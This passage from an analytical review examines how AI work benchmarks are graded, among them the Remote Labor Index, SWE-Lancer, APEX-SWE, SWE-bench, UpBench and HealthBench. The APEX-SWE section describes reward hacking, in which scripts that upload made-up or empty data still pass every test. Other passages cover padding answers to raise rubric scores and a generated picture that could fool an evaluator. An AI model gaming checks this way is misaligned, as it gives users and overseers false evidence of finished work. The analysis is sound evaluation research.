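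This doesn't show that the evaluators were guessing. p should be the rate at which a single evaluator votes to accept, which the paper does not report and which could be higher than the final score. Suppose that rate was 5% and the 94.4% refers to agreement between pairs of evaluators. Two evaluators would then disagree 5.6% of the time and both accept 2.2% of the time. When one accepted a deliverable, the other would also accept it 44% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. They would be agreeing more than chance predicts, but much less than 94.4% suggests. If p was only 2.8%, the lowest value that fits the reported figure, no two evaluators ever accepted the same deliverable.

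Raw agreement between evaluators becomes more informative as scores rise. At Fable 5's July score of 15.8%, evaluators would agree about 73% of the time by chance, so 94% agreement would be strong evidence that they apply the same standard. But the July update gives no agreement figure for the new models, and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page repeats the original figure. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex.

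Their audits provide better evidence about the launch scores. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, so few of the acceptances are likely to be mistakes. Two researchers also rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no wrongful rejections of the AI's work. With a sample of 50, however, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the best agent's true score would be about 8% rather than 2.5%, though nothing suggests that the rate was that high.

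Some evidence also suggests that evaluators judge quality similarly. In a separate exercise, evaluators compared two AI deliverables for the same project and said which was closer to being acceptable, or that both were equally close. Two evaluators picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time, compared with the 22% expected if they had chosen among the three answers at random. Evaluators can therefore mostly tell better work from worse, although this doesn't show that they agree on how good work must be to be acceptable.

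### Results from October 2025 to July 2026

Manus, a commercial AI agent, had the best score at launch, 2.5%. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, which fit a total of 240 projects, although the paper and the leaderboard page both describe a private test set of 230.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | OpenHands, a command-line scaffold |
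| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | OpenHands |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own product |
| By February 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Upgraded in-house scaffold |
| By February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Codex CLI, critic agent, $50 budget |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Claude Code, critic agent, $50 budget |
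| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code, critic agent, $150 budget |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, an earlier result from an incomplete evaluation. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains, this meant evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects. The model succeeded on 35 of them. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later score of 15.8% means 38 successes out of 240, so the model seems to have completed three of the 22.

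No scores seem to have been added since then. The leaderboard has no confidence intervals. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for Fable 5 would run from about 12% to 21%, narrow enough to distinguish it from every model tested at launch. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are five projects apart, which could easily be luck. First and second place were one project apart in October 2025.

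### Better models or a better setup?

In the launch evaluations, many failures had little to do with professional skill. Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 evaluations by the faults that evaluators described, which could overlap. Of the deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or otherwise faulty files and 14.8% were inconsistent. For example, one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

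Some of these failures may reflect the setup more than the model. Sessions on the computer-use scaffold were normally limited to one hour, while the median human time for the jobs was 11.5 hours. The $30 spending cap was rarely the problem, since the average deliverable cost $2.34. The scaffold also mattered, as GPT-5 scored 1.7% with a command line and 0.8% when it had to operate a graphical desktop. Brand and Burnham add that the machines lacked much of the relevant software, and that standard programs such as Photoshop do not run on Linux.

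The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI then installed more software and gave agents considerably more time. According to Brand and Burnham, Opus 4.5 still reached only about 4% with these improvements. More time and better tools therefore did not produce a large gain with the models of early 2026.

For the July results, the Center for AI Safety changed the setup again. Each model ran in its own company's coding agent, with an added tool for operating graphical programs and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. It had up to 24 hours and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent, the critic, opened the finished files and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would. It sent the work back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center reports that the critic improved results but gives no figure.

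The rise from 4.17% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects both a newer model and a much better setup. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 in the July setup, and the Center for AI Safety published no such result. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is much cleaner, because both ran in Claude Code with the critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it cost more per word, so the budget did not buy three times as much work. Even if the new setup explains the whole difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, most of the further rise to 15.8% for Fable 5 probably comes from the model.

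A client wouldn't care whether a good result came from the model or from the critic, and anyone who uses these models can build a similar loop, so the gain from the setup is useful in practice. But it makes the trend a poor measure of how fast models improve.

The critic also changes what evaluators have to look for. A second agent can catch cut-off videos and corrupt files, but the remaining faults may take longer to find. For an apartment redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator who opened only the picture would have been fooled. The Center for AI Safety found that its experimental automated judge overrated the newest models by a factor of two to three, and blames the judge's weakness at operating the software needed to inspect such files. Human evaluators can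 open the 3D model, but the July update doesn't give the time they now spend on each project.

### Longer jobs are not harder for AI

Researchers often summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by the freelancers' hours, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased.

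This is probably because the type of work matters more than its length. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do fairly quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. GDPval's win rates did fall with task length, but its tasks are mostly research and writing, so they vary less in type. The RLI result is also based on only 73 successes across the three models and on self-reported hours, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected.

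In February, Brand and Burnham suggested that RLI's scores are low because its projects take people longer and because models are weaker at images and sound than at text. The July data support only the second reason, so the average human completion time of 28.9 hours, often cited as a sign of RLI's difficulty, is a poor measure of how hard the projects are for a model.

### No client has accepted the AI's work

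RLI's greatest strength is that most of its projects began as real jobs, in which a client paid a freelancer to make something they needed, such as an animation or a floor plan. The researchers could choose which projects to keep, but they did not invent the need, and the freelancer's finished work shows what satisfied it. An acceptance in RLI is therefore better evidence that someone could use the deliverable as it stands than a win in GDPval is.

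However, the client accepted the freelancer's work but never judged the AI's. The evaluator has the brief but doesn't know the client's taste, plans or reason for ordering the work. *Tendem* (2026), a paper on a commercial platform that combines AI with human workers, argues that public benchmarks underrepresent ambiguous briefs and clients' personal preferences. It also treats quality, speed and price as separate customer concerns, whereas RLI's evaluators judge only quality. The argument is reasonable, although the company behind the platform benefits from the view that AI alone isn't enough.

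It's hard to say whether real clients would be stricter than the evaluators. They could be more lenient about a plain logo that cost a few dollars and arrived within the hour. They could also ask for changes, so a jeweller's client who dislikes the prongs on a ring might get better ones in the next version. But clients also use the work, and one who sends a 3D model to a manufacturer may discover a fault that an evaluator would miss in a 20-minute review.

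The comparison is also stricter than the one freelancers face. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects in which the freelancer had succeeded, so the human side never fails, although some real freelance jobs do. They did not test a second freelancer's work on the same projects in the same way, so nobody knows what score a competent human would get, and people may not reach an automation rate of 100% either.

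At a success rate of 15.8%, a client has to commission and check about six deliverables to find an acceptable one. At 11.4 minutes each, the checking takes a little over an hour, which is short compared with the median of 11.5 hours for doing the job, although a real client would have no reference deliverable to compare with. The runs may cost more than the checking. If every Fable 5 run had used its full $150 budget, each success would have cost about $950, compared with a freelancer's median price of $200. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that most runs would finish below it, but the July update does not give the average. A client could also save money by giving the model only the kinds of work it does well.

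## Priced freelance jobs graded by software tests: SWE-Lancer

In the Remote Labor Index, people decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025, mostly uses software for this instead. A model attempts programming jobs that clients once posted on Upwork and paid for, and automatic tests check its code. Each job that passes adds its original price to the model's total, so the best-known result is the amount of money a model would have earned.

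### Writing code and choosing a proposal

The benchmark has over 1,400 jobs, with payouts totaling more than $1 million. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* describes some as coding jobs and others as managerial. In a coding job, the model changes the software itself, whether by fixing a minor bug or building a large feature. Experienced engineers verified the tests for these jobs three times. These end-to-end tests run the whole application and use it as a customer would, for example by logging in, submitting a form and checking what appears on the screen. Many other coding benchmarks use unit tests, which call one piece of code directly. Unit tests can fail a good solution because it names or arranges things differently, a problem that end-to-end tests mostly avoid.

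In a managerial job, the model reads technical proposals and gets credit if it picks the one the original hiring manager picked. No other part of the five benchmarks asks a model to reproduce a real decision made on the client's side. However, the model can lose credit for a sensible choice if two proposals were equally good or the manager chose a freelancer they already trusted. Guessing would match the manager's choice half the time with two proposals and a fifth of the time with five. The review doesn't give the number of proposals, so it's hard to say how much better than guessing a given score is.

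In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and chose the same proposal as the manager on 44.9% of the managerial ones. It earned about $403,000, or roughly 40% of the $1 million total. That share is much closer to its managerial score than to its coding score, so unless the model did unusually well on expensive coding jobs, most of the money came from choosing proposals rather than from coding.

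A year later, coding scores were far higher. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026), passed 81.4% of jobs, according to codys9arage's *GPT-5.3-Codex Released*, a blog post that reproduces OpenAI's results table. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 76.0% and GPT-5.2 passed 74.6%. These scores are for a subset of the coding jobs called Diamond, and the review doesn't say which set Claude's 26.2% refers to, so the two years may not be strictly comparable. The table also gives only the percentage of jobs passed and omits the dollar figure that made SWE-Lancer unusual.

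No newer SWE-Lancer score seems to have appeared. The results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* opens with GDPval and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark whose tasks have no prices.

### Three meanings of a payout

People describe SWE-Lancer as payout-based, but a payout can serve three purposes in a benchmark. It can be a weight, so that a $1,000 job counts ten times as much as a $100 job. It can be evidence of demand, because somebody wanted the work enough to pay for it. It can also be a verdict on the deliverable being graded, if the client looked at that deliverable and paid for it.

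SWE-Lancer weights tasks by their payouts, which are good evidence of demand but don't show whether a client would have accepted the AI's work. No client saw that work, so tests stand in for the client's decision. Of payouts, test results and a client's decision, only the last comes close to the gold measure.

A payout is valuable evidence that someone wanted the work done, because a task invented for a benchmark can easily be one that nobody needs. It is weaker evidence of how much the work was worth. A client who pays $500 for a bug fix may be losing thousands of dollars a day to the bug, or may barely think the fix worth the money. The price also depends on how many freelancers want the job.

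GDPval bases its dollar values on wages, so they contain no evidence of demand. Suppose two tasks each take ten hours in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour. Both are worth $400 by this method, even if a client would have paid $1,500 for one to get an online shop working again and nobody would have paid anything for the other. However, wages can be used to value work that is never priced separately, which includes most of what salaried employees do. A benchmark of paid freelance jobs has to leave that work out.

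Noever and McKee built a benchmark modelled on SWE-Lancer but estimated the prices. They describe over 1,100 tasks with an average price of about $306 and a total value of roughly $1.6 million. However, 1,100 tasks at $306 come to about $337,000, and $1.6 million would require more than 5,000 tasks. Because the prices are estimates, readers can't check which figure is right by adding up payments.

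### Counting jobs and counting dollars

Let p be the price of a job, and let s be 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. With N jobs, the two ways of scoring are

counted score = sum of s / N

price-weighted score = sum of (p × s) / sum of p.

A model's price-weighted score equals its unweighted pass rate when it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive jobs. The price-weighted score is lower when the model succeeds more often on cheap jobs.

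Mazeika and colleagues published scores for the first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index both by number of projects completed and by project price, as reported by the freelancers. The six projects that Manus completed had cost $1,720, out of $143,991 for the full set, so its price-weighted score was about 1.2%, compared with 2.5% by count. Those six projects averaged $287 each, less than half the mean project price of $633.

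| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars "earned" | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, graphical desktop | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

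The models rank differently by projects completed than by money earned. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects, but Sonnet 4.5 earned about 50% more. GPT-5 completed four projects using the command line and earned more than Grok 4. Using the graphical desktop, GPT-5 completed two projects and earned the same amount as Grok 4.

The price-weighted score is more useful to a company that wants to know how much of its freelance budget AI could replace, while the count of completed jobs is more useful to someone with a long list of small jobs. Luck affects the price-weighted score more, because a few expensive jobs can determine most of it. Some of RLI's projects cost over $10,000, and an agent that completed one $10,000 project would earn 6.9% of the money, nearly six times as much as Manus did. In SWE-Lancer, one $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 fixes at $50 each.

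The amount a model earns in this sense also differs from the amount a client saves. If a model does a $200 job for $10 of computing, the client saves $190. If the computing costs $300, the client saves nothing, but the model still gets credit for $200. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, that can complete it. A $200 job that took $300 of computing would add nothing to this figure.

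### Wrong data that passes every test

A benchmark's result depends on whether its tests accept the right work, however it weights its jobs. The clearest evidence that tests may accept the wrong work comes from another benchmark, Mercor's APEX-SWE. In its Integration tasks, a model connects business services, such as a customer database, a helpdesk system and cloud storage. Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 public Integration tasks to see whether it compared the deliverable's content with the source that was supposed to determine it.

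In one task, the model has to write a script that uploads a file of user records, users.csv, to a dated folder in a simulated cloud store. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues ran the tests on the official solution and on three altered scripts. One altered script uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All four scripts passed all six tests. When the researchers added one check comparing the uploaded rows with users.csv, the official solution still passed and the three altered scripts failed.

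In a second, worse case, the task is to archive tickets from a helpdesk system. A script passes all 14 tests even though it never contacts the system. It uploads a table with headings but no rows and reports zero archived tickets.

The tests checked all the content that the source determines in 12 of the 25 tasks, some of it in 10 and none of it in 3. A deliverable could therefore contain wrong data and still pass in 13 tasks. Hua and colleagues confirmed this by running scripts in the two cases above and judged the other tasks from the code. Two authors, working separately, agreed on 21 tasks. A third later agreed on all 25, but the team had by then used the same tasks to clarify its definitions, so that agreement is less impressive.

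The gaps are mostly in tasks that produce collections of records. These make up 11 of the 13 tasks that are not fully checked, whereas 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, such as one support ticket copied to another system. Checking every row of a table takes more work than testing for one expected value, but a client who moves a customer database needs every row to be right.

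Mercor tried to prevent such problems. *APEX-SWE* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a check that the tests faithfully measure what was requested and leave no room for reward hacking, which means satisfying the test without doing the task. The makers also required a human-written solution to pass every test. That requirement shows only that correct work can pass, and finding out whether incorrect work fails requires running the tests on incorrect work, as Hua and colleagues did.

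The audit does not show that any model has exploited these gaps. Most passes may be honest, with the model simply reading the file and uploading it. The danger is greater when a developer trains a model on tasks with similar tests, because training rewards the empty table as much as the full one. SWE-Lancer's tests may be better because they run the application as a user would, but an end-to-end test can also check that a page of customer records appears without checking the records on it. There seems to be no comparable audit of SWE-Lancer.

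### Correct work that fails

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most cited coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model passes a problem if its code change satisfies the associated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. In an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

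A test rejects correct work when it requires something that the instructions don't mention, such as a particular function name. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* adds that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which helped them pass because they already had the information missing from the instructions. A flawed test can therefore favor a model that remembers the answer over one that solves the problem well.

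SWE-Bench Pro, which remained in OpenAI's results tables, had similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), published in October, reports that its makers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks (66%). This left 642 tasks, so they removed 89 and repaired 391. Some tests contradicted the instructions, some required behavior or names that the instructions didn't state, and others didn't check part of the required change.

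The makers first looked for these faults by having an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. A human auditor reviewed the results, and 161 tasks were flagged. The makers then ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each in two scaffolds, on every task and had an AI judge decide whether the model or the task caused each failure. This second audit brought the total to 200 flagged tasks by adding 39, so at least 280 of the changes must have come from other checks.

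Some of the repairs may not have changed any model's result. Still, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on the old version and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8%, and with faults in so many tasks, a difference of about one point is very weak evidence of which model a programmer should use.

### Maintainers reject about half of the passing patches

A more direct way to check the tests is to show code that passes them to the developers who would have to maintain it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said whether they would merge each one into the project's main code.

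METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed SWE-bench's tests. On average, the share that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. The maintainers objected to poor code quality, patches that broke other parts of the software and, in some cases, patches that failed to solve the main problem.

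Maintainers can be inconsistent or overly strict, so METR also had them review patches written by humans and adjusted the AI's merge rate accordingly. For example, if maintainers would merge 70% of good human patches and 35% of the AI patches that pass the tests, the AI's adjusted rate would be 35 / 70, or 50%. The estimate of "roughly half" already includes this kind of adjustment, so reviewer strictness doesn't explain it.

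Of all the evidence on software tests, this study comes closest to the gold measure. The maintainers know the code and have to fix it later if a patch is bad. But they reviewed these patches for a study and did not have to merge any, and only four maintainers, from three projects, took part. METR warns against reading the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do, because the agents had no chance to respond to comments. A human developer usually fixes a style objection the same day.

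The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models may write code that maintainers like better. Maintainers' approval seems to have risen more slowly than test scores, but the study's evidence for this is weaker.

If clients rejected half of the passing work in SWE-Lancer too, GPT-5.3-Codex's 81.4% would mean that about 41% of jobs were accepted. Nobody has measured the real acceptance rate, which could be well above or below that. It might be higher because end-to-end tests could catch more of the failures that maintainers found, and because a client who wants a quick fix might not care about untidy code.

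### UpBench starts from completed jobs but does not ask the clients

Upwork is in the best position to find out what clients would do. Its researchers built *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) from 322 jobs that freelancers had completed and clients had paid for. The jobs cover eight fields, including software, writing, accounting and translation. The researchers chose simple, well-defined jobs, each with a fixed price and a single payment.

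Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked each one as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Freelancers also grade the AI's work against this list, without using software tests. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every critical and important criterion. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. The agents were basic and had no web access, which probably held them back. But the published procedure gives the model the criteria along with the job, even on the first attempt, which is help that a freelancer answering a job post doesn't get.

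Completion rates varied widely by field. All three models did best or nearly best on software. Claude completed 68% of the software jobs, compared with 21% of those in administrative support. Some fields contain only a dozen or so jobs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that a high SWE-Lancer score may not carry over to other freelance work.

Unlike SWE-Lancer, UpBench also tests revision. When a model failed, it could try again using a freelancer's comments. With these second attempts counted, Claude's completion rate rose to 51.2%, Gemini's to 32.3% and GPT-5's to 33.5%. Yi and colleagues did not give the models a second try without comments, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the comments.

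The grading is a limited substitute for payment. Freelancers were told to write objective criteria that a grader could check within a minute or two, and to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality". This makes the grading easier to repeat, but it has the weakness that led Mazeika and colleagues to drop rubrics. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their criteria is not the same as client acceptance, because the criteria leave out taste, polish and communication. They also didn't measure how often two graders agree.

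As in SWE-Lancer, UpBench's payouts therefore weight the jobs and indicate demand for the work, but no client saw the AI's version. The freelancers who wrote the criteria didn't see the original deliverable, or the messages in which client and freelancer may have worked out what the client wanted. Upwork could gather much of the missing evidence by offering AI work on live jobs, with the clients' consent, and recording which clients pay, ask for changes or want a refund.

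## Physician-written rubrics applied by a model: HealthBench

In UpBench, freelancers wrote the criteria for each job and also did the grading. In HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones a response meets. Automated grading makes it affordable to test any model on 5,000 health conversations, but no physician reads the responses behind a model's score.

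### What the physicians do

Each conversation is between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a health professional, and ends with a message that the tested model has to answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations through synthetic generation and human adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail, and selected them for difficulty. Models generated most of them, so they are not a sample of what people ask in practice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes seven themes. The tasks include recognising an emergency, asking for missing details, summarising medical data, adapting advice to local resources and admitting that the evidence is weak.

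The 262 physicians came from 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* quotes one criterion that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in that study describe content to avoid.

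Physicians also graded a sample of responses so that OpenAI could check GPT-4.1's grading. The model agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 graded examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 among the physicians.

HealthBench checks the model's grades against physicians' grades on only 34 "consensus criteria", which are general statements that apply to many conversations, such as whether an emergency referral appears early and clearly. The check leaves out the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Those may be easier to grade, because many name a specific fact, but good agreement on the general criteria doesn't prove that they are.

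### How completeness can outweigh a dangerous omission

The score for a response is

(sum of points for the criteria it meets) / (sum of all positive points in the rubric).

Meeting a negative criterion lowers the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero before averaging, so a harmful response lowers the overall score no more than a useless one does. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe averaging first for a later version of the benchmark, so a harmful response can lower the average further.

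One user's message, which Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce, concerns a patient with hemophilia whose joint keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling despite treatment. They show four criteria:

- The response says to call for help in its first one or two sentences (+10).
- The response fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
- It mentions giving fluids to restore blood pressure (+7).
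- It gives a specific dose of the missing clotting factor (+8).

The assistant the researchers tested, a product of their own company, mentioned fluids but didn't say to call for help or give a dose. It earned 7 points and lost 10, and the resulting −3 out of a possible 25 was counted as zero. The penalty works as intended on these four criteria.

Suppose the rubric had five more criteria worth 5 points each, for details such as laboratory tests and follow-up. A long response that covers everything except the call for help would earn 7 + 8 + 25 − 10 = 30 of 50 points, or 60%. A short response that says only to call the emergency team at once and give fluids would earn 17 points, or 34%. A clinician with a bleeding patient would be much better off with the short response, despite its lower score.

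The problem also occurs without extra criteria. In another of their examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is deteriorating quickly and the assistant leaves out the urgent referral. The response still scores 50%, because staying relevant earns 5 points and the referral was worth only 5.

Reporting harmful content separately makes such failures visible. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's questions to test Google's AI-written summaries, which earned 38.2% of the available points. Where a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained one. The 38.2% alone does not show whether the summaries were incomplete or dangerous. The 22.2% still leaves out any harmful claim that the physicians did not anticipate when writing the rubric.

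### How often physicians disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the grades that OpenAI had collected to check its judge. The grades are 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one response. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The actual physicians agreed on about 78%, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Such disagreement is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance.

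Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in verdicts came from each source. The criterion explained 15.8%, because responses meet some criteria more often than others. The physician explained only 2.4%, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case.

That last figure includes real differences in quality as well as disagreement between physicians, since one response may clearly meet a criterion that another clearly fails. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. If two physicians give opposite verdicts on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. About 60% of the variation therefore comes from physicians differing over the same response, and a little under a quarter comes from real differences between responses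 on the same criterion.

Little predicted which cases would divide the physicians. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and medical specialty and the wording of the criteria also predicted little. Dropping the verdicts of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

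Most cases had only two graders, so when they disagreed, the data can't show whether one made a mistake or physicians in general are evenly divided. Telling these apart would take more graders per case, or the same physicians grading the same responses again. "The case" therefore covers whatever disagreement the criterion and the physician didn't explain, and some of that may be carelessness.

The disagreement also limits how well any grader can match these physicians. When two of them split, a verdict can match only one, so even an ideal grader could match only about 77.5% + 22.5% / 2 = 89% of their individual verdicts. GPT-4.1 may have room to improve, but these data can't show whether it is right on the cases where physicians disagree.

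Random errors mostly average out in a model's overall score, as in GDPval, but a consistent bias does not. If GPT-4.1 tends to grade confident responses more leniently, models that write confidently will score higher however many conversations OpenAI adds.

### HealthBench Professional and its physician baseline

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how models respond to clinicians. Physicians wrote the conversations around real clinical tasks, such as consultations about a patient's care, documentation and medical research, and three or more physicians adjudicated each rubric. OpenAI selected 525 conversations from 15,079, according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, and included some in which the physician tries to make the model fail. A newer model, GPT-5.4, grades the responses.

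OpenAI also had physicians write their own responses, with unlimited time and access to the web. These responses scored 43.7 out of 100. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reproduces the launch results, in which GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs GPT-5.4 with a setup for medical work, scored 59.0. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4, compared with 60.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a summary of OpenAI's results by the software company Vellum. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 scored 56.6.

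These scores don't show that Astra's answers are more useful than a physician's. Physicians rarely write chatbot-style replies, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* noted about a similar comparison on the original HealthBench. *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives some idea of the effect. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that the answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. A rubric score can't show whether physicians leave out a lot that matters or the rubrics ask for more than a reader needs.

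Having physicians compare whole responses is a better test of this. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate panel of physicians who reviewed 3,500 responses by models and by other physicians. The panel rated responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians' responses and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. This supports the rubric result, but OpenAI ran the study on its own product and doesn't say whether the panel knew which responses came from a model.

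An independent study in *Nature Medicine* compared three general-purpose models with two specialised clinical tools. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general-purpose models did better both on 500 HealthBench items and in a blinded review, in which 12 clinicians judged answers to 100 real questions from physicians. The rubric scores and the clinicians' judgments therefore favoured the same group, at least when the gap was large. The study did not compare the models with physicians' own answers.

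### Why OpenAI reports two scores

A longer response has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can gain points by adding unnecessary text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore gives both raw and length-adjusted scores. To set the adjustment, OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and estimated how many points the extra text added. A response loses 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters above 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter than that.

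For example, GPT-5.1's responses on HealthBench averaged 4,222 characters, so its adjusted score is 64.2 − 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 = 50.9.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Mean length | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Mean length | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
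| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest length-adjusted score. GPT-5.5 is slightly behind GPT-5 on both measures, so the benchmark shows no progress between the two. HealthBench Professional does show progress. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points before the length adjustment and 3.7 points after it, so part of the raw gain comes from longer answers.

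With the adjustment, padding helps a model's score less, but the method is crude because it deducts the same number of points for 500 extra characters whether they repeat a disclaimer or complete a discharge summary. OpenAI also estimated the rate from its own models, and another company's models may use the extra space better or worse. Readers can compare the adjusted and unadjusted scores to see how much depends on the correction. Other researchers have adopted the adjusted score. For example, *InclusionMed* (2026), a study of AI across a range of healthcare tasks, uses it for HealthBench Professional.

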